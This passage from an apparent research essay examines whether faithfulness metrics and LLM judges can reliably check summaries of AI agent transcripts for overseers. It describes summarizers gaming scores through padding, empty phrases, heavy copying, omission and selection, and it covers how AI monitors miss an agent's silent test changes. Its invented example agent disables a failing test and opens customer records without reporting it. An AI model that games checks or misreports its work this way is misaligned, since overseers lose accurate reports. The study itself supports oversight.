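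We would expect this if the metrics relied on surface features, but it isn't conclusive. Some human labels are wrong, and the classifier will often disagree with a wrong label, so mislabeled summaries tend to end up in the hard group. A metric that judged those summaries correctly would get a lower score.

### Corrections and harmless rewording

A more direct test is to change a summary and see what happens to its score. Ramprasad and Wallace tested metrics' sensitivity to errors using summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with their sources, each paired with a minimally corrected version. They also tested whether scores stayed stable when a GPT model rewrote summaries in ways meant to preserve the meaning, such as paraphrasing, shortening and reordering.

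GPT-4o-mini was the only metric that consistently responded to corrections and stayed stable under harmless rewording. QuestEval and SummaC barely responded to the corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered the score when a rewording introduced a harmless negation, such as changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize". Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked the rewriting model's work, so it may have introduced a few real errors, but that would hardly explain why some metrics failed to respond to corrections made by people.

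One of the edits added an irrelevant sentence from the source to a faulty summary without correcting the error. For most of the metrics, this often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did. Some increase is normal for a metric that averages sentence scores. If one of three sentences is false, the score is 0.67. Adding a supported sentence raises it to 0.75, while correcting the false one raises it to 1.00, an increase four times as large. Averaging alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

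Padding would also raise the scores of transcript summaries. Adding ten true but trivial claims, such as the names of files the agent opened, would raise the false Summary B's score from 3/4 (0.75) to 13/14 (0.93).

### What a judge knows and prefers

GPT-4o-mini did best in these tests, but an LLM judge may rely on its general knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with claims from Wikipedia and false versions of them, each paired with a document that supported it. When the document was true, the judge scored the unsupported claim higher than the supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the document was false, the supported claim contradicted what the judge had probably learned in training, and the rate rose to 3.1%. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims also shrank.

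An error rate of 3.1% is still low, and the judge mostly followed the document even when the document was wrong. But the experiment used encyclopedic facts, and a judge reading a transcript is more likely to apply general expectations, such as that tests pass after a repair. The experiment didn't measure how strongly such expectations affect the judge's verdicts.

Another common concern is that LLM judges favor text from their own model family, possibly because they score familiar text as more accurate. This bias would matter if one Claude model summarized transcripts and another graded the summaries. The bias is hard to detect from scores alone, since higher scores for the judge's own family could also mean that those summaries are better.

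Human labels can show whether a judge is lenient towards its own model family or that family's errors are harder to spot. Suppose judges from families P and Q both grade summaries by both families, and we look only at the summaries that careful readers found unfaithful. If judge P passes 40% of P's summaries and 25% of Q's, while judge Q passes 25% of P's and 40% of Q's, each judge is lenient towards its own family. If both judges pass 40% of P's and 25% of Q's, P's errors are probably harder to spot.

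### Empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace next tried to raise scores with text that contains no information about the source's subject. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries and found, among others, "the document" and "document discusses". They then added the unfinished sentence "The document discusses" to the end of summaries. In a second version, they added a sentence stating that the summary agreed with the document.

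These additions raised the scores of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by about 0.1 to 0.15 on average, roughly as much as a real correction did. The increase was often larger than the difference in score between summaries by small models, such as Llama-7B, and large ones, such as GPT-4. The phrases alone scored more than 0.2 higher than the actual summaries. In one example, chosen for its effect, MiniCheck's score for a false claim about water having "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just under its usual threshold of 0.5.

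The phrases had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's scores, so the weakness is in particular metrics, not in automatic scoring generally. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and stronger judges may well be affected no more than it was. For the affected metrics, an increase of 0.1 matters most near the threshold. If the threshold were 0.8, for example, the increase would lift Summary B past it, from 0.75 to 0.85.

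A metric's reaction to a summary ending in "The document discusses" matters, even though no sensible summarizer would write one, because ordinary text has similar effects. Copied wording and irrelevant source sentences both occur naturally, and the word pairs themselves came from high-scoring summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace give a weaker reason. They accept that such inputs may be unlike anything the metrics were built for, but answer that developers offer these metrics for any pair of source and summary. That is not fully convincing, because a tool can be useful within limits that its makers forgot to state.

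The reply is reasonable if nobody has adjusted the summarizer to the metric, but much weaker if someone has, because selection and training favor whatever scores well, whether or not it looks natural.

### Selecting, training and writing for a score

The simplest way to adjust summaries to a metric is to generate n drafts and keep the one with the highest score. This can make the chosen summary more likely to be faithful. In Godbole and Jia's tests, GPT-4-turbo passed an average of 88% of faithful single claims and 34% of unfaithful ones. If a metric passed whole drafts at those rates, and half of the drafts for a transcript were faithful, a draft that passed would be faithful 72% of the time instead of 50%.

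The problem comes from transcripts that the summarizer always gets wrong, perhaps because the agent's commentary is misleading. Suppose the summarizer always gets 20 out of 100 transcripts wrong and the other 80 right, and the metric's errors are independent across drafts. The table shows how many of the highest-scoring drafts would pass.

| Drafts per transcript | Faithful summaries that pass | Unfaithful summaries that pass | Unfaithful share of those that pass |
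|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 6.8 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 80.0 | 17.5 | 17.9% |
| 20 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 20.0% |

With one draft, the metric would stop about 13 of the 20 unfaithful summaries, and a person could look at those transcripts. With 20 drafts, practically everything passes, so the score no longer separates good summaries from bad ones. The metric is as accurate as before on any single draft, but the developer has given it 20 chances to make a mistake. In practice, drafts with the same error often have similar wording and get similar scores, so it would take more drafts to produce this effect.

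In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) chose among four drafts of each news headline, written by models that copied to different degrees. When they used human ratings to choose faithful drafts with little copying, annotators judged the chosen headlines faithful 98% of the time. When they used a metric fine-tuned on human labels instead, the figure was 84%, with about the same level of copying. An ordinary summarizer reached 83%, although it copied more. The 98% is inflated because they used the same ratings to choose and grade the headlines. Even so, the metric's errors probably eliminated most of the possible gain from selection.

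A developer who keeps only drafts with perfect scores will also keep a larger share of the short ones, even if the metric makes no mistakes. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, a summary with three claims has an 86% chance of being fully supported, and one with twelve claims has a 54% chance.

Reinforcement learning changes what the summarizer writes, while best-of-n selection can only choose among drafts it already writes. The summarizer writes several drafts, the metric scores them, and training makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A trick that occurs in 1% of drafts will appear at least once among 20 drafts for about 18% of transcripts, but training can make it appear in nearly every summary.

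A capable summarizer that knows how it will be graded may raise its score without either method. If its instructions say that a judge will check every claim against the transcript, it may take more care, as intended, but it may also leave out anything that is hard to verify, such as Summary C's remark that the task did not require the customer records. A developer could cause this effect by accident by pasting the grading rubric into the summarizer's prompt.

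### When training on a score helps

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) provides some of the best evidence for training on a metric. Roit, Ferret and colleagues trained a summarizer of BBC news articles with an entailment model's verdict as the reward, and added a standard KL penalty for moving too far from the original summarizer. The share of summaries that passed the entailment model rose from 64% to 95%. Human raters read 100 summaries from each version and found 27% of the original summaries fully supported, compared with 57% of the new ones. They also rated the new summaries better on salience and conciseness.

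The summarizer clearly improved, but the metric became much less useful for checking it. Before training, raters found 73% of summaries unfaithful and the metric rejected only 36%, so it must have passed at least half of the unfaithful ones. After training, raters found 43% unfaithful and the metric rejected 5%, so it must have passed at least 88% of the unfaithful ones. These bounds are rough, because the metric's figures cover the whole test set and the raters were told to reject any slight deviation. Still, an overseer who saw only the metric's 95% pass rate would badly overestimate the new summarizer's faithfulness.

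Most of the remaining errors were ones the entailment model could not detect. In 28 of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, the error was a small added detail, such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador although the article never mentioned his post. Roit and colleagues suspect that the entailment model passed many such details because it had learned them in training, which is similar to what happened with GPT-4o-mini and the altered Wikipedia articles.

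They also examined 60 cases in which the metric's verdict on a summary changed during training, usually from fail to pass. In 27 of them, the summarizer had dropped a detail. In another 13, it had used a broader description, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. Removing an unsupported detail is an improvement, but the summarizer is rewarded equally for removing a supported detail that the metric rejects. The smallest of the three models they trained dropped so much detail that its summaries were about half as long as the human-written ones.

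*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) also reports benefits for readers when a detector of unsupported content guides corrections to clinical summaries. These summaries scored 4.13 for consistency, compared with 3.03 after ordinary fine-tuning, and had the best human ratings for overall quality. A detector that identifies a specific unsupported condition or procedure shows what to correct, whereas a single score can be raised in many ways without correcting such errors.

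### More copying, emptier sentences, shorter answers

Copying wording from the source is often the easiest of those other ways to raise a score. Ladhak and colleagues trained four headline-writing models on examples with different amounts of copied wording. The model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and annotators judged its headlines faithful 72% of the time. The model that copied most took 87% of its words from the source, and its headlines were judged faithful 89% of the time. One method they tested for improving faithfulness used DAE to choose which words the model should learn from. It raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 86.3%, but it also increased copying. Interpolating between the four models suggests that the same amount of copying would have produced about 87.5% faithfulness without the method, and so that the method added nothing beyond copying.

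Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, explain why a faithfulness reward encourages this. They studied systems that answer questions from retrieved passages, where the reward was the share of sentences that a checker found supported. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that are supported, the reward is:

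R = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

In one collection of summaries with human labels, 1.9% of the sentences copied from the source were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of those the model wrote itself. At those rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from 40% to 70% would raise a reward equal to the share of supported sentences from 0.92 to 0.95, even though the model's own sentences would be no more reliable.

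Training produced much larger changes. The table shows some results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model. An empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward (%) | Copied words (%) | Words per answer | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 |
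| Faithfulness reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| Reward with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 |

With the plain reward, the model earned a nearly perfect score by writing very short, mostly copied answers. A measure of whether the answers contained the expected facts fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but the answers became emptier and refusals more than doubled. The copying penalty reduced copying, but the model then refused most questions. All three versions scored higher than the untrained model, so the reward did not reveal these problems.

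These were answers to questions, and a summarizer has less opportunity to refuse. But the reward is nearly the same fraction that many faithfulness metrics compute. Copying may also be useful in a summary of a transcript, since an exact line from a test log is better evidence than a paraphrase. Shorter and less informative summaries would be more harmful, because saying little is the easiest way to get a perfect score.

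A summary can also be padded with claims that add little information. *Core* (2024) identifies two ways to raise the share of correct claims: adding vague claims that are trivially true, and repeating or paraphrasing the claims most likely to be true. "The agent worked on the company's software" would get the same credit as "The agent disabled a failing test", and a summarizer could get that credit several times by rewording the first claim.

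### Rewards for detail and relevance

The obvious remedy for short or empty text is to reward something else as well. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried this for long answers to factual questions. Their metric checks claims against web search results, so it measures factuality rather than faithfulness, but the pressures are similar. When they fine-tuned a model on the most accurate of ten answers to each question, the share of correct claims rose by 10.9 percentage points and the number of correct claims fell by more than a quarter. (The fine-tuning also taught the model to write out its reasoning first, so selection may not explain all of the change.)

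They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of up to three parts:

R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of correct claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o, which was not used in the training, preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's.

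| Parts of the reward | Correct claims (%) | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Rewarding detail improved accuracy and the number of correct claims, but it made the answers worse because the model added true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, it responded to a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Only the versions with a reward for relevance and little or no weight on detail were both more accurate and at least as useful as the original.

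Even rewarding accuracy alone did not make answers shorter here, probably because of the extra 1 in the denominator. One correct claim out of one scores only 0.50, while 30 out of 40 score 0.73, so the formula favors longer answers.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of training for factuality, including Chen and colleagues' method, and could not fully reproduce the results of any. On a common benchmark, no method was significantly better than the same model without the factuality training, with two exceptions on long answers. Their version of Chen and colleagues' method used only a tenth of the original training, so its small gains are weak evidence against the original result.

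More importantly, Amatya and colleagues found that removing irrelevant claims lowered the measured accuracy of every method that gave long answers, by 4 to 15 percentage points. They also found that a method designed for short questions reduced long answers to a single word. The same training signal can therefore have opposite effects on different tasks, and a summarizer that behaves well on short transcripts may not behave well on long ones.

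### Credit for grounded sentences

Pham and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts from the reward. A sentence gets credit only if the passages support it, it is not mostly copied, and the question alone does not support it. Training then compares each sentence with all other sentences written for the same question, so an empty sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer.

Across four models and five collections of questions, this reduced the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38%, as judged by a model from a different family. The number of supported self-written sentences rose by a median of 46%. The models did not copy more, write emptier sentences or refuse more often, but they became too reluctant to refuse questions that the passages could not answer.

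A developer could apply the test for emptiness to transcripts by using the task instruction in place of the question. A summary would get no credit for saying "The agent was asked to fix the payment module", which follows from the instruction alone, but it would get credit for saying that the agent disabled a test, which only the rest of the transcript supports. The developer would probably want to drop the rule against copying, at least for tool output.

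### Several judges and held-out metrics

Using more than one judge is another common remedy, but it matters whether the extra judge is used to select drafts. If two judges each pass 34% of unfaithful drafts and their errors are independent, both would pass about 12% of them. But if a developer generates 20 drafts per transcript, at least one will satisfy both judges for about 91% of the transcripts for which every draft is unfaithful. A judge not used in the selection would still pass only 34% of the chosen drafts.

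Held-out metrics work less well if they have the same biases as the metric used for training. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, a question-answering metric outside the reward also rose, from 41 to 55, and human raters confirmed the improvement. But two held-out checkers that Pham and colleagues used also marked copied sentences as supported more often than self-written ones in almost every test, so the share of sentences they mark as supported would tend to rise with copying too. A held-out metric is most informative alongside direct counts of copying, length and empty claims, which would have exposed all the shortcuts in the Qwen experiment.

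The remaining check is to have people label summaries produced with the same selection or training as the ones an overseer will read. Pham and colleagues did this for one of their models on 250 questions, and annotators found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. For a summarizer of transcripts, the labels should also be used to count how many unfaithful summaries the metric still catches, since Roit and colleagues' results imply that a summarizer can improve while its metric stops catching most of the remaining errors.

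## Long and technical sources

Most of the tests described so far used news articles, dialogues or short answers, which a checker can read whole. Premise 4 of the argument for relying on a score is that the score still agrees with careful readers when the source is a long technical transcript. Length makes some claims much harder to check than others, and code and logs are very different from the prose that researchers designed most metrics for.

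### Truncation, chunks and retrieval

The most basic problem is that the source may be too long for the checker. Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) note in *LongDocFACTScore* that metrics built on older language models have to cut off more than half of a long document on average, and the scientific articles in their tests averaged only about 3,200 and 6,500 tokens. If such a metric read only the start of the invented payment agent's transcript, its input would include the task instruction and the first edits but not the test results, so even the true claim "255 tests passed" would look unsupported. Newer checkers can read more. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used a version of MiniCheck that accepts 32,000 tokens, which is only about 6% of a 500,000-token transcript. Some current language models accept around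 a million tokens, so an LLM judge can often read the whole record, though each check then costs more.

The usual remedy is to compare each summary sentence with only a few pieces of the source. Bishop and colleagues' metric, also called LongDocFACTScore, works like this:

1. It converts every sentence of the summary and the source into a numerical representation of its meaning.
2. For each summary sentence, it finds the three source sentences with the most similar representations.
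3. It adds the sentences just before and after each of these, which makes three short snippets.
4. It scores the summary sentence against each snippet with an existing metric and keeps the highest score.
5. It averages the results over the summary.

As a formula:

score = (1 ÷ J) × Σⱼ max [metric(sⱼ | snippet 1), metric(sⱼ | snippet 2), metric(sⱼ | snippet 3)]

Here J is the number of summary sentences and sⱼ is the j-th. The existing metric is BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary sentence given the snippet.

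The metric scores each snippet alone, so it would probably reject Summary C's remark about the customer records. Godbole and Jia found the same weakness in other metrics that split the source. Joining the snippets before scoring would help only if the search had found both passages.

A search can also miss evidence that shares no words with the claim. The agent may have disabled the failing test by adding a one-word skip marker to a test file. A search for "One test kept failing, and the agent disabled it" would probably return some of the many places where the agent discusses the failing test, but not that edit. Summary C's most important claim would then be marked unsupported, even though the evidence is in the transcript.

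### Counts, absences and reversals

Summary A's claim that 255 tests passed is easy to check if the test program prints a total. Suppose instead that the agent ran the tests in three batches, in which 100, 100 and 55 passed. No passage would then contain the number 255, and a metric that keeps the best single match would find only passages that seem to contradict the claim. The checker would have to find all three batches and add up their passes, without counting a test twice if the agent reran a batch. If the log has a regular format, a short program would probably do this more reliably than a language model. Research on long documents seems to have neglected claims that can only be checked by combining passages, and none of the studies discussed below gives separate results for them.

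No single passage can support a claim such as "The agent did not open any customer records", so a checker that works chunk by chunk has to look for an access in every chunk. A transcript of 500,000 tokens makes 1,000 chunks of 500 tokens. Suppose that the checker wrongly flags an access in one of every 1,000 harmless chunks, and that its errors are independent. The chance of no false alarms in a harmless transcript is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the checker would reject the true claim about 63% of the time.

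A metric that keeps the highest of 1,000 scores is also more likely to pass a false claim, because any of the 1,000 passages might seem to support it. Searching for a few relevant passages first and scoring only those reduces this risk. Bishop and colleagues found a hint of this effect. Kendall's τ between their metric and human labels was 0.610 with three snippets per summary sentence and 0.575 with every snippet in the article. The difference is small, and the articles were short compared with a transcript.

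Later events can also reverse earlier ones. If the payment agent deployed to staging and rolled the deployment back ten minutes later, the claim "The new version is running on staging" would be false. The passage that records the deployment would still support it, and a metric that keeps the best match would ignore the rollback. An overseer needs the latest relevant event, which may not be the one that most resembles the claim. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) address such cases by instructing AI monitors to distinguish attempted actions from successful ones and to account for later user messages that reject or replace an earlier decision. An LLM judge could follow the same instructions if it were given both events. SummaC, AlignScore and LongDocFACTScore can't, because their formulas ignore where in the record a match occurs.

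### Scientific articles and whole books

To test metrics on long articles, Bishop and colleagues built the LongSciVerify dataset. They took 15 biomedical articles from PubMed and 15 articles, mostly in physics, from ArXiv, and summarized each article with three different summarizers. Three experts per collection judged three sentences from every summary. The table shows how well some metrics agreed with the experts, measured by Kendall's τ over 45 summaries per collection. The last column covers 40 summaries from LongEval, an older dataset of PubMed articles.

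| Metric | LongSciVerify, PubMed | LongSciVerify, ArXiv | LongEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| BARTScore on the truncated article | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| QuestEval | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| FactCC | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 |

The first two columns are weaker evidence for retrieval than they appear, because the LongSciVerify experts did not read the articles. For each summary sentence, they saw the two most similar snippets, which Bishop and colleagues had chosen with the same kind of search that the metric uses. If the search missed the evidence, the experts and the metric would both reject the sentence, and the miss would count as agreement. In one published example, an expert accepted a summary's claim that a gene occurred in 98% of bacterial samples. The snippet with that figure describes an earlier study, and the expert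 could not check what the article itself had measured.

The LongEval annotators considered the whole article, and LongDocFACTScore's τ on LongEval was 0.29, less than half as high and barely above ROUGE-2's. LongEval also used different summarizers, and its annotators agreed with each other less, so the missing passages may not explain the entire drop. Still, the LongEval result is more relevant to an overseer, who wants to know what a reader of the whole record would conclude.

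Books come closer to transcripts in length. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, avoided the cost of having people read long texts by recruiting 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. The 26 books averaged about 121,000 tokens. Five language models summarized each book, GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers labeled every claim. This still took about 11 hours and $200 per book. (Nobody reads agent transcripts for pleasure, so the same labels for transcripts would cost far more.)

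Kim and colleagues then asked LLM judges to check 723 of the claims, of which readers had marked 69 as unfaithful. They varied the evidence that the judge received:

| Evidence | Judge | F1, unfaithful claims | F1, faithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.167 | 0.305 |
| Five retrieved passages | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.249 | 0.779 |
| Quotations that the readers chose | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.259 | 0.675 |
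| Whole book | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.386 | 0.932 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.582 | 0.955 |

F1 for unfaithful claims combines the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful claims that the judge flags. A judge that flagged every claim would score 0.174, so retrieval was only a little better at finding errors than flagging everything. The high scores for faithful claims mean little, because about 90% of the claims were faithful.

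The most informative result is in the third row, where GPT-4-Turbo was given quotations that readers had picked out. It did no better than with automatic retrieval, and worse than with the whole book. Finding the right passage was not enough, because a short quotation often lacks the context needed to judge the claim. About half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning to refute. Some readers also struggled to choose any quotation for broad claims, and one remarked, "I could recite the entire book." A summary that calls an agent "cautious throughout" would be hard to check against quotations for the same reason.

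All these judges date from early 2024, and current models would probably score much higher. The comparison between kinds of evidence is likely to remain accurate for longer than the scores, although a better judge may also make better use of a short quotation.

### Law, medicine and other unfamiliar text

Much of a transcript is logs, code and other text that isn't prose. Many metrics split the source into sentences, but a log may have no full stops. In code, a single symbol can decide whether a test runs, and an entailment model trained on pairs of ordinary sentences may process that symbol incorrectly. Evidence from other specialized text gives some idea of how much these problems matter.

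Mujahid and colleagues tested six metrics on summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and sets of computer science papers. They repeated Ramprasad and Wallace's test of whether scores stay stable under harmless rewording. BARTScore was fairly stable on the stories and the papers but fell after nearly every kind of edit to the legal summaries. AlignScore also dropped sharply on the legal text. MiniCheck was the steadiest, though it again had trouble with harmless negations, especially in the legal summaries.

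A metric that is stable on one kind of text can therefore be unstable on another. Mujahid and colleagues also found the metrics less reliable on claims that resemble many parts of the source. Giving the metrics more text around each retrieved sentence helped only in some domains. They did not compare the scores with human labels, so the results concern only stability.

Medicine provides human labels for technical text, though not for long text. For *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had three language models write plain-language summaries of 115 clinical trial abstracts. Two senior medical students rated the 345 summaries from 1 to 4 on how well they described the patients, the treatment, the comparison treatment, the outcomes measured and the findings. The abstracts averaged only 344 tokens, so any checker could read them whole.

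The metrics still agreed only weakly with the experts about single summaries. Kendall's τ with the average expert rating was 0.29 for QuestEval and QAFactEval, 0.24 for AlignScore and 0.15 for DAE. GPT-4 as a judge reached 0.48, while three smaller language models stayed below 0.1. The metrics agreed with the experts at the system level, but there were only three systems. Alpaca, which the experts rated highest, also copied by far the most from the abstracts, so a metric that only rewarded copying would have ranked it first too.

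These figures probably make the metrics look worse than they are. The experts gave the lowest rating to anything a summary left out, and most faithfulness metrics ignore omissions by design. An overseer would agree with the experts that omissions matter, but the experts' disagreement with the metrics doesn't show that the metrics misjudge whether a source supports a summary's claims.

Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, report much closer agreement on the same kind of source. Their dataset has 152 abstracts of melanoma trials and 1,799 very short summaries, each about one aspect of a trial, such as its funding or its side effects. A language model has to write the summary, cite the sentences behind it, and mark the exact phrases in those sentences that matter. The metrics score these three parts separately. On 160 outputs from one model, the Spearman correlations with human judgments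 were:

- 0.79 and 0.80 for the content of the summary
- 0.79 and 0.82 for the cited sentences
- 0.63 and 0.68 for the marked phrases

The phrase-level metrics agreed with people least, but they still did better than any metric in FactPICO. A small part of the gap comes from the choice of statistic, since Spearman's correlation is usually higher than Kendall's τ. For GPT-4's scores on the findings in FactPICO, for example, Spearman's is 0.52 and Kendall's is 0.41.

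The tasks differed more. A summary in MAPLE averages 21 words and answers one question, while those in FactPICO cover a whole trial. Chu and colleagues also had a human-written reference for every summary, which their content metrics use in place of the source. Their annotators made the same yes-or-no decisions as the metric, such as whether a cited sentence supports a claim, instead of giving an overall opinion. Chu and colleagues then combined these decisions with the metric's own formula. The correlations therefore show that the program makes these decisions much as a person would, but they can't show that the formula measures what an expert cares about, which is closer to what FactPICO tested.

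An overseer could use this by asking for summaries that are easier to check. For example, "Did the agent change any tests?" calls for a short answer with an exact quotation from the transcript, which a checker is more likely to judge correctly than a page about the whole run. Still, in MAPLE, even the model that was best at marking phrases missed about a fifth of the ones people had marked, in abstracts of only about 300 words.

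### Monitors on agent records

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark from agent records themselves. AgentMonBench, which they released in October 2026, tests AI monitors, whose job is to read what a coding agent did and point out decisions that a user should check. It has three subsets with 100 examples each:

- SpecGAP deletes requirements from a task document. The monitor sees the shortened document and the finished code, and has to find the 484 rules that the code follows but the document no longer states.
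- SilentSwap keeps the document and changes the code. Each example contains five changes that contradict the document but still pass the existing tests, such as accepting an answer with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only the record before the objection, and has to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it.

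Two people independently reviewed the labels and agreed on 92.4% of them for SpecGAP, 93.6% for SilentSwap and 93.0% for FeedbackTrace. A language model had drafted many of the labels. On FeedbackTrace, the reviewers changed the cited evidence in 36 of 100 sessions, so a benchmark that relied on the drafts would have penalized monitors for correct answers.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. They also tried organizing the record before the monitor reads it. A program that uses no language model cuts the record into pieces, notes where each came from, and groups the pieces that belong to one activity. For a session record, it groups a user's request with the agent's actions and reply. It then links related groups into a graph. For the payment agent, the request to fix the module, the edit that disabled the test and the agent's final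 report would end up side by side, however far apart they were in the transcript.

The table gives the eight models' average score with the original record and with the graph, and the best score any model achieved with the graph. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Subset and task | Original record | Graph | Best with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP, identify the missing rules | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
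| SpecGAP, locate the code behind them | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| SilentSwap, explain the changes | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| SilentSwap, locate the changed lines | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace, identify the decision | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace, cite a correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The graph helped most with locating evidence and less with understanding it. Sun and colleagues also divided the FeedbackTrace sessions into thirds by length for three of the models. When these models used the original record, their average score for citing evidence fell from 0.67 in the shortest third, where the typical session had about 9,500 tokens, to 0.42 in the longest, where it had about 86,000. Length may not be the only cause, since longer sessions may also contain subtler decisions.

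The same three models sometimes failed even when they had the graph. The text the monitor had received contained the relevant events in every such failure on FeedbackTrace and in roughly three quarters of those on the other two subsets. Longer inputs and better retrieval alone would therefore not have fixed most of these errors.

AgentMonBench tests monitors, and its scores don't apply to faithfulness metrics. A monitor has to decide which of many decisions matters, and on FeedbackTrace it fails if its choice differs from the user's. A metric is given the claim and only has to check whether the record supports it, which is usually easier. The monitors also ran with reasoning off or set to low, and stronger models are now available.

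The failure analysis is still relevant to premise 4, because an LLM judge reads the same kind of record. It is evidence against assuming that a judge will be reliable just because the whole transcript fits in its context window. Some monitors also raised too many alarms. In a separate test with 50 FeedbackTrace sessions that needed no warning, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 84% even with the graph, while GLM-5.3 flagged 16% but caught only 54% of the sessions that did need a warning.

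### Faithfulness checks on agent records

Very few studies have compared automatic checks with human judgments of summaries of an agent's record. The closest is *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, in which an LLM judge and a human annotator rated the same 86 narratives of what an agent had done while answering questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) planted false reasoning in records of tool-using agents to test whether an automatic evaluator would label each step correctly, but it did not involve summaries.

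The human compared each narrative with the agent's record, while the judge compared it with a structured report that lists what the task required and what evidence the agent had for each requirement at each step. A language model proposes the entries in the report, and a program discards any entry that doesn't point to a real part of the record. Under strict scoring against a human's reconstruction of the same records, these reports got 82% of the details right, compared with 6% for reports that a language model wrote in one go. This is further evidence that organizing a record before judging it helps a great deal.

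The judge flagged 14 of the 16 narratives that the human had found unfaithful, a better detection rate than the 2024 judges achieved on ordinary text. However, the published percentages imply that it also rejected about 20 of the 70 narratives that the human had accepted. Nearly all of these false alarms were for narratives written without the report the judge was using. The judge rejected about half of the faithful narratives in that group, perhaps because they mentioned true things that the report had left out. It was much worse at checking completeness, flagging only 9 of the 25 narratives in which the human found essential information missing.

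About 2 in 52 of the narratives that passed were unfaithful, and this is the error rate that would matter most to an overseer. The result is encouraging, but it rests on only 12 different questions, and many of the cases were easy, since the human had accepted all 32 narratives from the best of the three methods. The judge also never had to deal with the original record.

No published study appears to have given a faithfulness metric long agent transcripts and their summaries, then compared its scores with labels from people who had searched the transcripts. Premise 4 is therefore mostly untested, and the studies of articles and books give more reason to doubt it than to assume it.

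SilentSwap would be a good starting point for part of such a test. In the example above, the claim "An answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly" is true of the original code and false of the altered code, so a metric should give it a lower score when the altered code is the source. The dataset contains 500 such changes, each with a test that passes on the original code and fails on the altered version. A researcher could therefore measure how often a metric's score drops as it should, without collecting new human labels. This would cover only claims about code, and people would still need to go through the transcripts to check claims about what an agent did, in what order and with what result.

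## Why a fully supported summary can still mislead

Even a metric that judged every claim about a long transcript correctly in such a test would give Summary A a perfect score, and the summary's reader would still not learn that the payment agent had disabled a test and opened customer records. Premise 5 of the argument for relying on a score is that a supported summary tells the overseer what matters and that the record behind it is true. This premise can fail because the summary leaves something out, or because the transcript is false or incomplete.

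### Precision and recall

Let S be the set of claims in a summary, T the set of claims that the transcript supports, and K the set of facts in the transcript that the reader needs. Then:

faithfulness = |S ∩ T| ÷ |S|

completeness = |S ∩ K| ÷ |K|

The bars stand for the number of items in a set, and S ∩ T contains the claims in both S and T. Faithfulness is therefore a form of precision, and completeness a form of recall. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) defines its two scores this way.

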